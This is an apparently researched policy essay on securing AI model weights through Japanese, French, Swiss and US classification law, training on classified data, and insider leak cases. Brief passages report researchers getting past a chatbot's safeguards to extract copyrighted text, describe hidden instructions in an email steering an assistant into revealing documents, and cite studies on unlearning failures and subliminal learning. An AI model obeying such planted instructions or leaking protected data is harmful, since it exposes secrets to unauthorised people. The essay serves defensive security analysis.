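A laboratory can get secure rooms and cleared staff only if its government has a legal system that recognises them. Japan had such a system for defence and diplomacy but almost nothing for civilian technology until May 2025. Under its new law, a ministry can make research results secret before they exist if the researchers have agreed to this by contract. This rule could suit model weights well, but by the end of 2025 the government had approved no companies or institutes to hold such secrets.

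### Why Japan passed a second secrecy law

Japan's 2013 secrecy law covers only information on defence, diplomacy, counter-espionage and counter-terrorism whose disclosure could seriously damage national security. According to the Tokyo law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2024), this left less sensitive government information unprotected. The *Outline of the Act on Critical Economic Security Information* (2025), by the Japanese export control association CISTEC, relates this gap to Japan's agreements with other countries. The 2013 law protects what those countries would mark Top Secret or Secret, and the 2024 law adds an equivalent for Confidential.

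The government had also become more worried about economic threats. KDDI Research's *Trends in Japan's Security Clearance Legislation* (2026) mentions semiconductor shortages, cyberattacks on infrastructure and the loss of advanced research to other countries. It also presents the law as a way for Japanese companies to join international security projects. A foreign government can't show classified plans to an engineer whose clearance it doesn't recognise, and companies had complained to Japanese officials about being left out.

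An expert panel began work in February 2023, and parliament passed the bill on 10 May 2024, according to Anderson Mori & Tomotsune's *Enactment Of The Act On The Protection And Utilization Of Important Economic* (2024). The law took effect on 16 May 2025, 27 months after the panel began work, even though Japan already had a secrecy law to use as a model. Ministries could still let staff without the new background check handle the information until 14 May 2026.

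### What a ministry can make secret

Under the law, published in English as Japanese Law Translation's *Act on the Protection and the Utilization of Critical Economic Security Information* (2024), the head of a ministry or agency "designates" information, which is Japan's equivalent of classifying it. The information must not be public, and its disclosure must threaten national security enough to require special secrecy. It must also concern either essential public services or the supply chains of critical products, which can include computer programs. Within those fields, the law covers:

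- measures, plans and studies for protecting the services and supply chains from outside attack;
- their weaknesses, innovative technologies related to them, and other important security information about them;
- information from foreign governments and international bodies about protecting them;
- the work of collecting and organising some of this information, and the government's ability to do it.

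Japan's clearance system mainly covers information the government already holds. It does not cover a company's trade secrets, even if the company has shared them with officials. A ministry that combines data from several companies into a new analysis can designate the analysis, but the Cabinet Office's *Matters to Be Set Out as a Supplement to the Operating Standards* (2024) treats the companies' original data as separate.

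The exception is research that a ministry commissions. If an approved contractor has agreed to do the work, the ministry can designate results it doesn't possess but expects the contractor to obtain. Government standards also allow designation before the information exists, if it is certain to appear and officials can fully identify it.

A designation lasts for up to five years. Officials must check at least once a year whether its conditions still hold, and the ministry must lift it early if they don't. Officials can renew a designation for up to five years at a time, to a normal maximum of 30 years. They can extend it to 60 years with the cabinet's approval, or longer for a few things such as intelligence sources. The five-year limit suits model weights because they lose value quickly.

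### How people and companies qualify

Nobody undergoes the background check without consenting to it. The Cabinet Office normally investigates on the ministry's behalf, and the ministry then decides. Investigators look at:

- links to espionage or sabotage against critical services and supply chains;
- criminal and disciplinary records;
- past mishandling of information;
- drug use;
- mental disorders;
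- drinking habits;
- debts and other financial circumstances.

Officials also collect the names, birth dates, addresses, and current and former nationalities of close relatives, in-laws and anyone who lives with the person being checked. They can question acquaintances and request reports from employers or banks. A successful check is valid for ten years, and another ministry can normally reuse the findings. Someone who fails usually learns why and can complain to the head of the ministry that made the decision.

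A company needs suitable rooms and equipment, and a contract that names a security manager and identifies the workers who will handle the secrets. The ministry assesses these arrangements, and standards may differ somewhat between ministries.

A person who leaks designated information they handle at work faces up to five years in prison, half the maximum under the 2013 law. A careless leak can bring up to a year. Courts can also fine the leaker's company. An outsider who steals the information faces up to five years, but only if they wanted to help a foreign country, profit illegally or cause harm. A hacker who stole model weights and posted them out of a belief in open science might therefore escape this charge, though probably not one for breaking into the computer.

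### What happened in the first year

The Cabinet Office's *Report on the Designation of Critical Economic Security Information* (2026), the first annual report to parliament, has the most recent full figures. By the end of 2025, nine government bodies had designated 20 items. The foreign ministry was responsible for five. Four were about the design of codes for diplomatic messages, and one was information about quantum technology received from a foreign government. Other items included the encryption used by Japan's navigation satellites and an analysis of the stations where international undersea cables come ashore. The communications ministry had lifted one designation, on radio frequencies used by US forces in Japan.

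| May to December 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Items designated | 20 |
| Documents containing designated information at the end of the year | 43 |
| Background checks requested from the Cabinet Office | 217 |
| People whose assessment was complete | 18 |
| People who failed | 0 |
| People who refused or withdrew consent | 5 |
| Companies approved | 0 |
| Reports of wrongdoing in how officials handled the system | 0 |

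All 18 people cleared were officials, 17 of them at the Cabinet Office. Jiji Press' *Japan Clears 18 Officials to Handle Economic Security Info* (2026) reported that the nuclear regulator had requested the most checks, 68, and that nobody had requested one for a private employee. Ministries could still use unchecked staff and may have sent their requests late in the year, so the small number of completed checks isn't good evidence of long waits.

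Officials received three enquiries about the system, one from a company and two from people undergoing checks. In the worst mistake found, the nuclear regulator sent the Cabinet Office the name and birth date of someone who had refused a check. The Cabinet Office then reminded every ministry of the rules.

An inspector in the Cabinet Office, who is meant to work independently, reviews the designations. By the end of March 2026, the inspector had found 12 of them proper and was still examining the other eight, according to the inspector's *Report on Measures Taken* (2026). The inspector also told the Public Security Intelligence Agency to correct some documents because staff had marked whole pages as secret without showing which passages were secret.

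The expert panel that comments on the annual report asked why no companies had joined. It suggested checking whether they had heard of the scheme, found it too expensive or saw no use for it, and whether ministries had anything they wanted to share. The panel also worried that a small group of cleared employees could grow used to the secrets and develop its own careless habits. An AI institute should take that risk seriously, since it would probably let only about ten people read the weights.

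### Weights at a Japanese public institute

RIKEN and AIST, Japan's best-known public research institutes, depend heavily on public money, but they are separate legal bodies and don't appear to count as government agencies under the law. A ministry would probably have to approve them and sign a contract with them, as it would with a company. The defence ministry's procurement agency, by contrast, has already made the head of its in-house innovation institute responsible for any designated information there, so the agency could designate weights that the institute trained.

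If RIKEN trains a model with its ordinary public funding, the exception for commissioned research doesn't apply, because no ministry commissioned the work. A ministry could ask for a copy and designate that copy, but RIKEN would still have its own. If a ministry commissions the model, the result depends on what the model can do.

| Model | Could the ministry designate the weights? |
|---|---|
| Finds weaknesses in the software that controls power stations | Yes, before training begins |
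| General-purpose model that unexpectedly learns to break into networks | Probably, once a test shows the ability and if the contract allows it |
| Helps design dangerous viruses | Doubtful, because the link to public services and supply chains is weak |
| Lightly modified copy of an open-weight model | Hardly, unless the changes add something dangerous |

The power station model fits best because the ministry knows its purpose from the start, and the weights will contain information about weaknesses in an essential service. With the general-purpose model, officials can identify the file in advance but can't show that its disclosure would threaten national security until it has been tested. The law also refers to results that the contractor is expected to obtain, which covers future checkpoints more clearly than those already on the institute's disks.

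The ministry would have a better case arguing that the model helps people attack infrastructure than arguing that the model is itself a critical program on which the economy depends. A model that hospitals and banks used every day could be such a program, but a thief who copied the weights wouldn't stop the hospitals from using them. For the virus model, the 2013 law might be more useful because it covers counter-terrorism, though to use it the ministry would have to expect more serious damage from a leak.

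Foreign researchers could stay on the project if they passed the check, since the law doesn't require Japanese citizenship, but the questions about relatives' nationalities could discourage people from applying. Recruitment would also become less predictable. The institute could have candidates checked before hiring them, but the Cabinet Office warns that nobody can tell candidates how long the result will take.

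University partners would face a bigger obstacle, because an approved contractor may not pass designated information to a partner. Each university would need its own approval, secure rooms and contract with the ministry. The law lets ministries share information with foreign governments and international bodies that protect it equally well, but it has no similar provision for foreign universities. A joint project with a European laboratory would therefore have to share the weights through the laboratory's government or keep them in Japan.

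### The objections and the government's answers

The Japan Federation of Bar Associations opposed the law, arguing that its scope was too vague and that the checks intruded too far into people's private lives. The government responds that officials must designate as little information as possible, for as short a time as possible, and may not use the law to hide wrongdoing. Two parliamentary committees also monitor the law. Officials designated only twenty items in the first seven and a half months, but this doesn't resolve the lawyers' concern about how far the law allows ministries to go.

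Trade unions are more concerned about pressure at work. Rengo, Japan's largest union confederation, accepts the law's purpose, but its *Trade Union Action Following the Entry into Force of the Act* (2025) asks for strict safeguards against human rights violations and unfair treatment of people who undergo the checks. The government replies that the checks are voluntary and that employers may use the results only to protect the secrets. Both claims are formally correct, but the ministry tells the employer whether a worker passed, failed or refused, and an engineer who has to leave the company's most important project is unlikely to feel that the choice was free.

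The safeguards on background checks are also weaker than those on classifying documents. The independent inspector can review designations but not background checks, and a complaint about a check goes to the ministry that carried it out. An outside body with the power to overturn a refusal of clearance would address the unions' concerns better than another promise of fairness.

Many Japanese scientists distrust secret research for historical reasons. After the Second World War, the Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, declared that they should not do research for war. It reaffirmed this in 2017 and warned that defence funding allowed too much government intervention in research. The 2024 law does not affect most scientists because it does not apply to research that no ministry has commissioned. Scientists at public institutes have less protection, since the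 institute's management signs the contract and may be reluctant to turn down a large grant.

The strongest argument for the law is that Japan can't join its allies' classified projects without it. In AI, those projects could include running a licensed American model on a Japanese government network or jointly testing an unreleased one. But the new law only covers information up to about the Confidential level. Weights that an ally marked Secret would need protection under the 2013 law, so the two systems would have to work together. No companies had approval by the end of 2025, so the benefit to industry was still hypothetical.

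### Restricted laboratories in France

France often protects sensitive research by controlling who enters the laboratory. A 2011 decree allows the government to create restricted zones (*zones à régime restrictif*) around research that could help a foreign military, weapons programme, terrorist group or economic competitor. Anyone, French or foreign, who wants to work, do an internship or prepare a doctorate there needs permission from the head of the institution, who must first get the ministry's approval. Entering without permission can lead to up to six months in prison.

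Scientists in a zone can usually still publish their results, because the zone doesn't make every document classified. This is useful for weights because the institute could put the machines and their administrators in a zone, leave everyone else in ordinary offices, and publish papers on the training methods. But some French computer scientists have objected to the zones because the checks delay hiring and make it harder to receive visitors.

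A zone protects the weights only while they stay inside it. If an administrator emails the file to a colleague outside the zone, it arrives with no secrecy marking, and the colleague may not know that it needs protection. France can still classify particularly dangerous information under its separate defence secrecy rules, but keeping information in a zone doesn't automatically classify it.

### Switzerland's definition of harm

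Switzerland's Information Security Act, in force since January 2024, has three classification levels: internal, confidential and secret. Officials choose a level based on how seriously disclosure would harm the country's security, foreign policy, economic policy or ability to make decisions. The law also provides for background checks and for security reviews of companies that do sensitive federal work.

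This definition would cover dangerous weights more easily than Japan's, because officials don't have to connect the weights to infrastructure or a supply chain. A federal office that commissioned the virus model could classify it because of the harm it might do. But the Act applies mainly to federal authorities and their contractors. ETH Zurich and EPFL are more independent, and it would have been odd to apply the Act to a model they built for public release, such as Apertus.

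### A design for a public AI institute

A public AI institute would do best to start with something like a French zone, covering the computers that hold the weights and the few people who can copy them, from the first checkpoint onwards. Most researchers could then use the model through an interface and publish as usual, and the institute wouldn't need to decide on the first day whether the model was a state secret.

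For a particularly risky model, the institute should add a Japanese-style contract before training. The contract would specify which test results allow the ministry to designate the weights, who may keep copies, and what happens to students and partners who lose access. The machines' administrators would also need background checks before training, since otherwise a dangerous result halfway through would leave nobody allowed to handle the weights. Limiting the designation to five years, with annual reviews, would make it harder for officials to keep an outdated model secret out of habit.

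Japan could build most of this under its existing law, but parliament would have to widen the covered fields to include other serious dangers, as the Swiss definition does. Parliament should also let an outside body hear appeals from researchers who fail the check. A cautious ministry could apply the wider definition to almost any capable model, so the law should also require a comparison with models that anyone can already download.

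## Training on classified data and the status of every later copy

Training a model on classified documents changes its weights, so every later copy may contain pieces of those documents. Using a model to answer questions about a classified document doesn't change its weights, so they retain none of the document. US classification rules cover how to mark a report based on classified sources, but their drafters didn't have model weights in mind.

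### The Pentagon's plan

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the US Defense Department was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the training would take place in accredited data centres, using a copy of the company's model. The department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. Officials planned to test how well models worked after training on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images, before using classified data.

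There seems to have been no public announcement since then that the training has started. In May the department approved eight companies to run AI on its classified networks, including those that handle secret data, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The approval covered using models, not training them. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in a July letter (Warren, 2026) that the department had told Congress almost nothing about the contracts except that they allowed any "lawful operational use".

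The published contracts don't settle the question either. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI that call for "iterative refinement" of models and let the companies receive military test datasets. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that OpenAI's February 2026 contract for classified networks has a heading about the "refinement" of special national security models, but that the government redacted everything under it. Refinement could mean training on classified data or something as minor as writing better instructions.

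Brandon Stackpole, a US Army programme manager, writes in AFCEA's *Building a Specialized GPT* that this kind of training is already happening behind isolated networks. His opinion piece is weak evidence because it doesn't name a project. Computing power for such work is on its way. In July the cloud company CoreWeave and the defence contractor Leidos announced plans to run an AI cloud in accredited data centres for US intelligence and defence (Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*). Outsiders may not learn much more soon. The Pentagon's AI office changed its name and redesigned its website in November, and experts urged it to resume sharing more with the public (Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

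### Why training differs from reading

When someone asks an ordinary model about a secret report, the software puts the report's text into the prompt. The software can first check whether that person may see the report, as the Terrier chatbot at Los Alamos does.

Training removes that check because it spreads the information through the weights, and anyone who can question the model might get some of it out. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* says a model trained on classified records could give more accurate and detailed answers about situations the public never heard of. It also reports a warning from Aalok Mehta, an AI policy specialist, about sharing one such model across the department, where people hold clearances that don't entitle them to each other's secrets.

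On 30 March, a couple of weeks after news of the Pentagon's plan, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) issued Notice 2026-01 on classified information and AI. ISOO (2026) forbids agency staff to enter classified information or controlled unclassified information into an AI system that is connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control or to anything else without the necessary approval. It advises agencies to bring their security, information technology and classification staff together before allowing such information on any AI system.

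The notice also sorts AI systems into three types. An open system can keep learning from its users. A closed system stays fixed until its developers change it. An asymmetric system takes in outside information, such as web pages, but doesn't pass on what its users type. These types help in judging whether a user's secrets might escape, but help little with secrets already in the weights. A model trained on Secret reports and frozen on an isolated network would count as closed, yet it could still reveal one department's reports to another. The notice doesn't mention training on classified data, the status of weights or derivative classification.

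### Secret data and secret abilities

Derivative classification means marking new material as classified because it contains or reveals information that is already classified. The decision doesn't require a senior official. Under eCFR's *Classification*, the US rules for contractors, a company's employee makes it when they "incorporate, paraphrase, restate, or generate in new form" classified information. The employee must have had training in the previous two years. They follow the markings on the source documents or a classification guide from the agency, list the sources, and carry forward the longest secrecy period among them. An exact copy keeps the original's status, so it doesn't need a new decision.

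These rules work reasonably well for a model that contains secret data, though the paperwork would be odd. A model trained on two million reports would need a list of two million sources, and one report with a 25-year secrecy period would set the declassification date for the whole file.

The rules are a poor fit for a model that learns to uncover secrets from public data. Suppose a model trained only on public satellite photographs learns to find submarines that their navy thought were hidden. There is no secret document whose marking an employee could copy, so an official with original classification authority would have to decide, using the damage test. The nearest existing rule covers compilations of unclassified facts that reveal something sensitive when combined. Under the government-wide regulation, eCFR's *Classified National Security Information* (2010), people should refer a compilation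 to such an official if it reveals something new that may need classifying. But someone has to test a model to discover its ability, whereas a reader can see what a compilation reveals.

If a company found the submarine ability in its own model, outside any classified contract, the contractor rules would make that information eligible for classification only if it incorporated classified information the company had already received. Read literally, the rules would still require the company to guard the file and ask the agency for a decision, even though the agency could only decline to classify it. The limit on eligibility does not apply to nuclear weapons information.

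### How much text can come out

Whether a trained model contains its training documents is partly a factual question. The public experiments use books and web pages because researchers can check the model's answers against a text they already have.

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) cut books into short overlapping passages. They gave a model the first 50 tokens of each passage and calculated the probability that it would reproduce the next 50 exactly. The 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had a better than even chance of doing this for about 42% of the first Harry Potter book, but did far worse on most of the other books. The web is full of quotations from Harry Potter, so the model had probably seen those sentences many times.

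Commercial chatbots have filters that might prevent this. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four chatbots and measured how much of the same book each reproduced in long, nearly word-for-word passages. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced about 77% and xAI's Grok 3 about 70%. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced about 96% after the researchers got around its safeguards, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reproduced 4% before refusing to continue. The spread between these models, which are now old, suggests that refusals help a good deal, but a thief who takes the weights can remove the refusals.

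A model can also memorise only a limited amount. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, so the models could reproduce them only by memorising them. The models stored about 3.6 bits per weight. If that figure holds for much bigger models, which the experiment didn't test, a model with 400 billion weights could store about 180 gigabytes. If it was trained on 50 trillion tokens, which take up around 200,000 gigabytes, it can't have memorised more than a tiny part of them word for word.

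That is only mildly reassuring for secrets. Two million reports of 5,000 tokens each come to 10 billion tokens, or about 40 gigabytes, and a developer may train a model on a small set of documents several times. A spy may also need only a few bytes, such as a submarine's maximum depth. In *Position*, a paper from Microsoft, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) stress that a model can also leak by paraphrasing what it learned, which a test for exact wording would miss.

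A thief who has both a fine-tuned model and the original can compare their weights to learn about the training data. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses the difference between the weights to pick out public web documents resembling the hidden training data. On a task of sorting news stories by subject, a model trained on those documents was right 80% of the time, compared with 65% for randomly chosen documents and 88% for the real data. The method didn't recover the original text, so an enemy could use it more easily to learn what subjects an agency had trained on than to learn the secrets in the data, though sometimes the subject is itself secret.

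### A family tree of one model

Suppose a defence agency hires a company to train its 400-billion-weight model on those two million Secret reports about a foreign navy. The company produces a full fine-tune and an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour without changing the original weights. It saves checkpoints during training and makes a compressed copy that stores each weight less precisely. Later it generates text with the fine-tune and trains a smaller model on some of that text.

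| File | What the rules imply | Where they run out | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Unclassified | Its public training text may include leaked secrets | Nobody has to |
| Fine-tune | Secret | Nobody can show which reports it still contains | A company employee, following the agency's guide |
| Adapter | Secret | No rule covers the base model while the two are joined | The same employee |
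| Checkpoints | Secret from the first training step that uses a Secret report | An early one may hold nothing recoverable | The same employee, in practice through software |
| Compressed copy | Secret | Heavy compression may destroy the secrets | Only the agency can lower the level |
| Distilled model | Depends on the answers used to train it | It may gain an ability without any secret text | The employee for secret data, an authorised official for an ability |
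| Synthetic text | Depends on what each passage reveals | There may be too much to review | The employee, or the agency in doubtful cases |

Leaked information stays classified under the contractor rules even after it becomes public, and a contractor has to report an employee who downloads it. A base model trained on much of the web almost certainly had leaked diplomatic cables in its training data. A strict reading of these rules might require a defence contractor to report a security incident if it downloaded an open-weight model. Officials evidently don't read the rules that way, since the Pentagon runs commercial models on its unclassified systems.

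The order of training affects how checkpoints are classified. Stackpole describes a first stage that uses only unclassified military text, so checkpoints from that stage could normally stay unclassified. Every checkpoint saved after the switch to Secret reports should be marked Secret, even if the model has been trained on only one such report. This is cautious, but testing each checkpoint for traces of a single report would cost more than guarding it.

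The adapter creates a security problem that the marking rules don't address. If it is 1% of the size of a 400-gigabyte base model, it takes up only 4 gigabytes. If a limit on a machine's output meant that stealing the full model took 63 years, stealing the adapter would take less than eight months, or under six hours with a thousand sessions running at once. A thief who could get the base model elsewhere would need only the adapter. Laboratories that rely on the size of the weights for protection should therefore guard adapters more closely than their size suggests.

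An agency can treat a base model joined to a Secret adapter much as it treats an email with a secret attachment. Under the contractor rules, an email with no classified text of its own takes the attachment's classification level, but its text stays unclassified. By analogy, the base model needs Secret handling while it is joined to the adapter, and an unmodified copy elsewhere remains unclassified. If the company merges the adapter into the base weights, it creates a new Secret file.

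#### Distilled models and synthetic text

If the answers used for distillation contain Secret information, the new model is Secret for the same reason as the fine-tune. The case is harder if a company first has reviewers remove every classified answer. The rules then imply that the distilled model is unclassified, even if it has become very good at finding submarines.

The review might also miss something that isn't visible in the text. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They trained another copy of the same base model on the lists, and the share of answers in which it named the owl as its favourite animal rose from 12% to more than 60%. The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different bases. The experiment shows that a person who reads the training text and finds nothing wrong can't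 always predict what a model will learn from it, though it doesn't show that facts, such as a submarine's position, can pass between models this way. An agency should test a distilled model before releasing it, and using a different base model for it would be a sensible precaution.

Synthetic text is easier to review in principle, because a reviewer can compare it with the classification guide as they would an analyst's report. But models make things up. If a model invents a maximum depth for a submarine and happens to be right, the sentence reveals classified information, whatever its origin. A wrong figure reveals no secret by itself, but a reviewer who released only wrong figures would help a careful reader work out the right one.

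The volume of text is the bigger problem. A thousand sessions at 50 tokens a second each would generate about 4.3 billion tokens a day. A reviewer reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would cover 120,000 words, so the agency would need about 27,000 reviewers. It would probably leave nearly all the text on the classified network and review only what someone wanted to take off it.

Software may do some of that reviewing. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that in October the Pentagon ordered a trial of an Air Force system that uses AI to help classify information. If the trial succeeds, the system is to become the department's single reference for original classification decisions. Hundreds of authorised officials now make those decisions with old software and many errors. Josh Wallin, a researcher at the Center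 for a New American Security, told Lawrence that automation could reduce mistakes but could also spread them faster. He also worried that an adversary could piece together a secret from individually harmless fragments. That danger would grow if one model wrote the fragments and another cleared them one at a time.

#### Settling the questions in advance

An agency can answer most of these questions before training by writing a classification guide. The government-wide rules require a guide to state precisely which information needs protection, at what level, why and until when. For this project, the guide could classify every file produced by training on the reports as Secret, leave the base model unclassified, and keep distilled models Secret until the agency has tested them. The agency would have to give the company this guidance as part of the contract.

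A company that thinks the agency has classified too much can challenge the decision. If it hears nothing for 120 days, it can go to the interagency appeals panel, which has a long backlog. Meanwhile, it has to protect the file at the higher of the two levels in dispute.

The contract should also cover the end of the project. A contractor must return any material the government supplied or was due to receive, but it may keep copies for two years unless the agency objects. During that time, the company's copies would need the same protection as the agency's. The choice of supplier also matters because an adapter works only with the base model it was trained for. An agency that changed suppliers would have to train a new adapter and still guard or destroy the old one. By September 2026 the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified systems off Anthropic's models, according to an official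 cited in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

### Who may use the model

Who may query a fine-tuned model marked Secret depends on the need-to-know rule as well as the marking. Bhatt and colleagues propose that if a developer fine-tunes a public model on sensitive documents, only people entitled to see every one of those documents may use the result.

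Suppose three people hold Secret clearances and an agency has four sets of documents.

| | Ship movements | Missile tests | Fuel stocks | Manuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analyst | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Missile engineer | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Supply officer | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

A model's permitted users are the people entitled to every document set it was trained on. If A(d) is the group entitled to document set d, the permitted users are the intersection of A(d) over all the training sets.

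| Training documents | Permitted users |
|---|---|
| Manuals | All three |
| Manuals and missile tests | Analyst and engineer |
| Manuals and ship movements | Analyst and supply officer |
| Manuals, missile tests and ship movements | Analyst |
| Manuals, ship movements and fuel stocks | Supply officer |
| All four sets | Nobody |

The model trained on the most material has no permitted user, and neither does any other model trained on both missile tests and fuel stocks, because none of the three people can see both. Bhatt and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between covering more people and covering more documents. They suggest looking for the combination with the most permitted pairs of person and document. Here, manuals with missile tests and manuals with ship movements tie at four pairs each. Finding the best combination is very hard in a large organisation, so they use a shortcut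 that starts from groups of people who already share access. Microsoft sells a product based on it.

The group of permitted users can shrink quickly. If 1,000 people each had access to a random 99% of 500 document sets, the expected number entitled to all 500 would be 1,000 × 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about seven. Real permissions aren't random. Colleagues on one project usually see the same files, so an agency would do better than that within a project and perhaps worse across projects. The group also changes over time, because an engineer who moves to another job and loses access to one set should lose access to the model on the same day.

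Separate adapters are one way around this. The agency could train one adapter on each document set and load only those a user is entitled to, so everyone would get some help from every set they can read. The analyst would get three, the engineer two and the supply officer three, all on the same base model. But an adapter trained only on missile tests can't learn how the tests relate to ship movements, and adapters may not work well when combined. The agency would also have more small, valuable files to guard.

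#### Is the rule too strict?

The rule blocks some harmless uses. A model trained on two million reports may have retained nothing from a particular one. Intelligence agencies let analysts who have read Top Secret sources write Secret summaries for a wider audience, and a supporter of looser rules could argue that a well-trained model should be allowed to do the same.

The comparison with an analyst is weak, though. An analyst can understand why a source must stay hidden, and faces prison for revealing it on purpose. Stackpole similarly writes that nobody can clear an AI as they would a person, so trust has to come from the system around it.

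Bhatt and colleagues considered the usual technical alternatives and found them all too weak for this purpose. An output filter can look for a name or a number, but it can't tell whether an answer came from a document that the user isn't allowed to see. Differential privacy, a training method that adds noise, limits how much any single document can affect the model. When its privacy parameter ε (epsilon) is 1, adding or removing one document can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. But military secrets tend to appear in many reports, and if the same secret appears in 20 documents, the guarantee for all of them together weakens to a factor of e<sup>20</sup>, about 485 million, which is no protection. The developer could add more noise, but the model would learn less from everything else.

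Keeping classified documents out of a model's weights and looking them up for each question avoids most of the difficulty, and probably suits most offices better than fine-tuning. It still needs an access rule. When an assistant drafts an email from one officer to another, it should use only documents that both may read, because a hostile recipient could hide instructions in an earlier message to make it reveal others. Fine-tuning can teach a model a field's vocabulary and habits of reasoning more thoroughly than a few documents in a prompt, and each answer costs less. An agency might fine-tune on the manuals that everyone can see and look up the rest.

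### Spills and forgetting

A spill happens when classified information gets onto a system that isn't approved for it. Security staff normally isolate the machine, find all the copies, and delete them or destroy the drives. That works when the secret is in an email, but if a Secret report gets into the training data of an unclassified model, deleting the report doesn't remove whatever the model learned from it.

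The surest remedy is to go back to a checkpoint from before the model read the report and train again without it. For a fine-tune, a machine like Venado could do this in a few hours. For a large original training run, it is much more work. If the report appeared after 33.4 trillion of the 50 trillion tokens, the laboratory would have to return to checkpoint 33 and repeat 34% of the run. It would also have to find every adapter, compressed copy and distilled model descended from the later checkpoints, including any already given to partners. Keeping a record of which data went into which checkpoint takes little work by comparison.

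Developers would much rather make the model forget classified information. "Unlearning" methods train a model further so that it stops producing certain information, but the information may only be hidden. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that models treated with unlearning methods designed to preserve their other abilities kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose. After the researchers compressed the models to four bits per weight, a routine way to make them cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83%. Unlearning had changed the weights so slightly that rounding them during compression largely undid it. An official could therefore test and approve the full-sized model, and a compressed copy could still reveal the secret.

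Leaving information out from the start works better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on text from which they had filtered material related to biological threats. The models stayed poor at the subject through as much as 300 million tokens of further training on it, far longer than models given the other safety treatments tested. They could still use the missing information when someone put it in the prompt. That is a weakness for a developer worried about bioweapons, but an agency with secrets to protect might want it, because the agency can then decide what the model reads for each person and each question.

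## What leaks by cleared insiders show

A laboratory can keep outsiders away from its weights, but at least a few administrators must be able to read the file, and any of them could copy it. Nobody has publicly reported a cleared person stealing a model this way. In three earlier, fairly similar cases, a scientist copied nuclear weapons codes, a programmer took the CIA's hacking tools and a technician posted intelligence reports online. All three had passed background investigations.

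### Wen Ho Lee and the weapons codes

Wen Ho Lee held a Q clearance and worked in the Los Alamos division that designs thermonuclear weapons. He helped write programs, called codes, that simulate a weapon's behaviour. Like model weights, these codes were files that took years of expensive work to produce and that a rival could run on its own computers.

In 1993 and 1994 Lee collected codes and design data on the classified network, labelled them unclassified and moved them to an open network accessible from the internet. He had no tape drive, so he used the computer of a colleague in another division, who showed him how to make tapes. The copying took nearly 40 hours over 70 days, according to Attorney General Janet Reno and FBI director Louis Freeh (*Statement for the Record*, 2000). By 1997 the laboratory allowed tape drives on secure computers, and Lee made a tenth tape directly.

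Monitoring software flagged the transfers in 1993, but it was flagging about 180 users a week, so Lee didn't stand out. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001) found that an official knew about the warning and did nothing. In 1994 the FBI opened an investigation into a claim that Lee had helped Chinese scientists with codes, but it didn't examine his computer. Agents discovered the copying in March 1999, when they searched his office and found a list of the files. By then Lee had deleted many of them. The laboratory had cut off his access in December 1998, but its computer help desk didn't know why his account was blocked and restored it when he asked.

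The FBI mainly suspected Lee of giving China the design of the W-88 warhead but never proved it. Prosecutors charged him with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear data, and he pleaded guilty to one. Reno and Freeh stood by all 59 counts but acknowledged that the FBI had no direct evidence that he passed classified information to a foreign government. The Irish Times' *Los Alamos scientist freed* reported that Lee swore he had never given the files to anyone. Seven tapes were missing, and shortly before his plea he revealed that he had also made copies, so outsiders can't tell whether the secrets got out.

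The government handled the case badly. It kept Lee in solitary confinement for nine months after a laboratory official testified that the files could "change the global strategic balance", and then agreed to free him. An FBI agent had to correct testimony from the bail hearing. Judge James Parker sentenced Lee to 278 days, about the time he had already served, and apologised for how the government had held him (ABC News' *Wen Ho Lee Freed After Guilty Plea*). The Senate report raised the question of whether officials had used the harsh conditions to extract a confession, but rejected the accusation that they had targeted Lee, who was born in Taiwan, because of his ethnicity.

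Lee later sued over leaks to the press about the investigation. CBS News' *News Firms Settle With Wen Ho Lee* reported that he received $895,000 from the government and $750,000 from five news organisations. A similar case could drive away more talent than a thief would from AI laboratories that rely on foreign-born researchers.

### Joshua Schulte and the CIA's hacking tools

Joshua Schulte wrote hacking tools for the CIA from 2012 to 2016 and for a time administered one of the servers. In April 2016, after a dispute with a colleague, he restored his own access to a project that managers had taken from him. They noticed, warned him and ordered the removal of developers' administrator rights. According to the Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*, he had secretly left an administrator session open. After his colleagues went home on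 20 April, he used it to copy the whole archive of tools from the backups and delete hundreds of log files.

The CIA discovered a cleared insider's theft of its data on 7 March 2017, when WikiLeaks began publishing the material. The *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) estimated that he took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The range is this wide because the network didn't monitor users' activity or keep thorough server records. The task force admitted that if a foreign state had received the data and kept quiet, the agency might still not have known about the theft.

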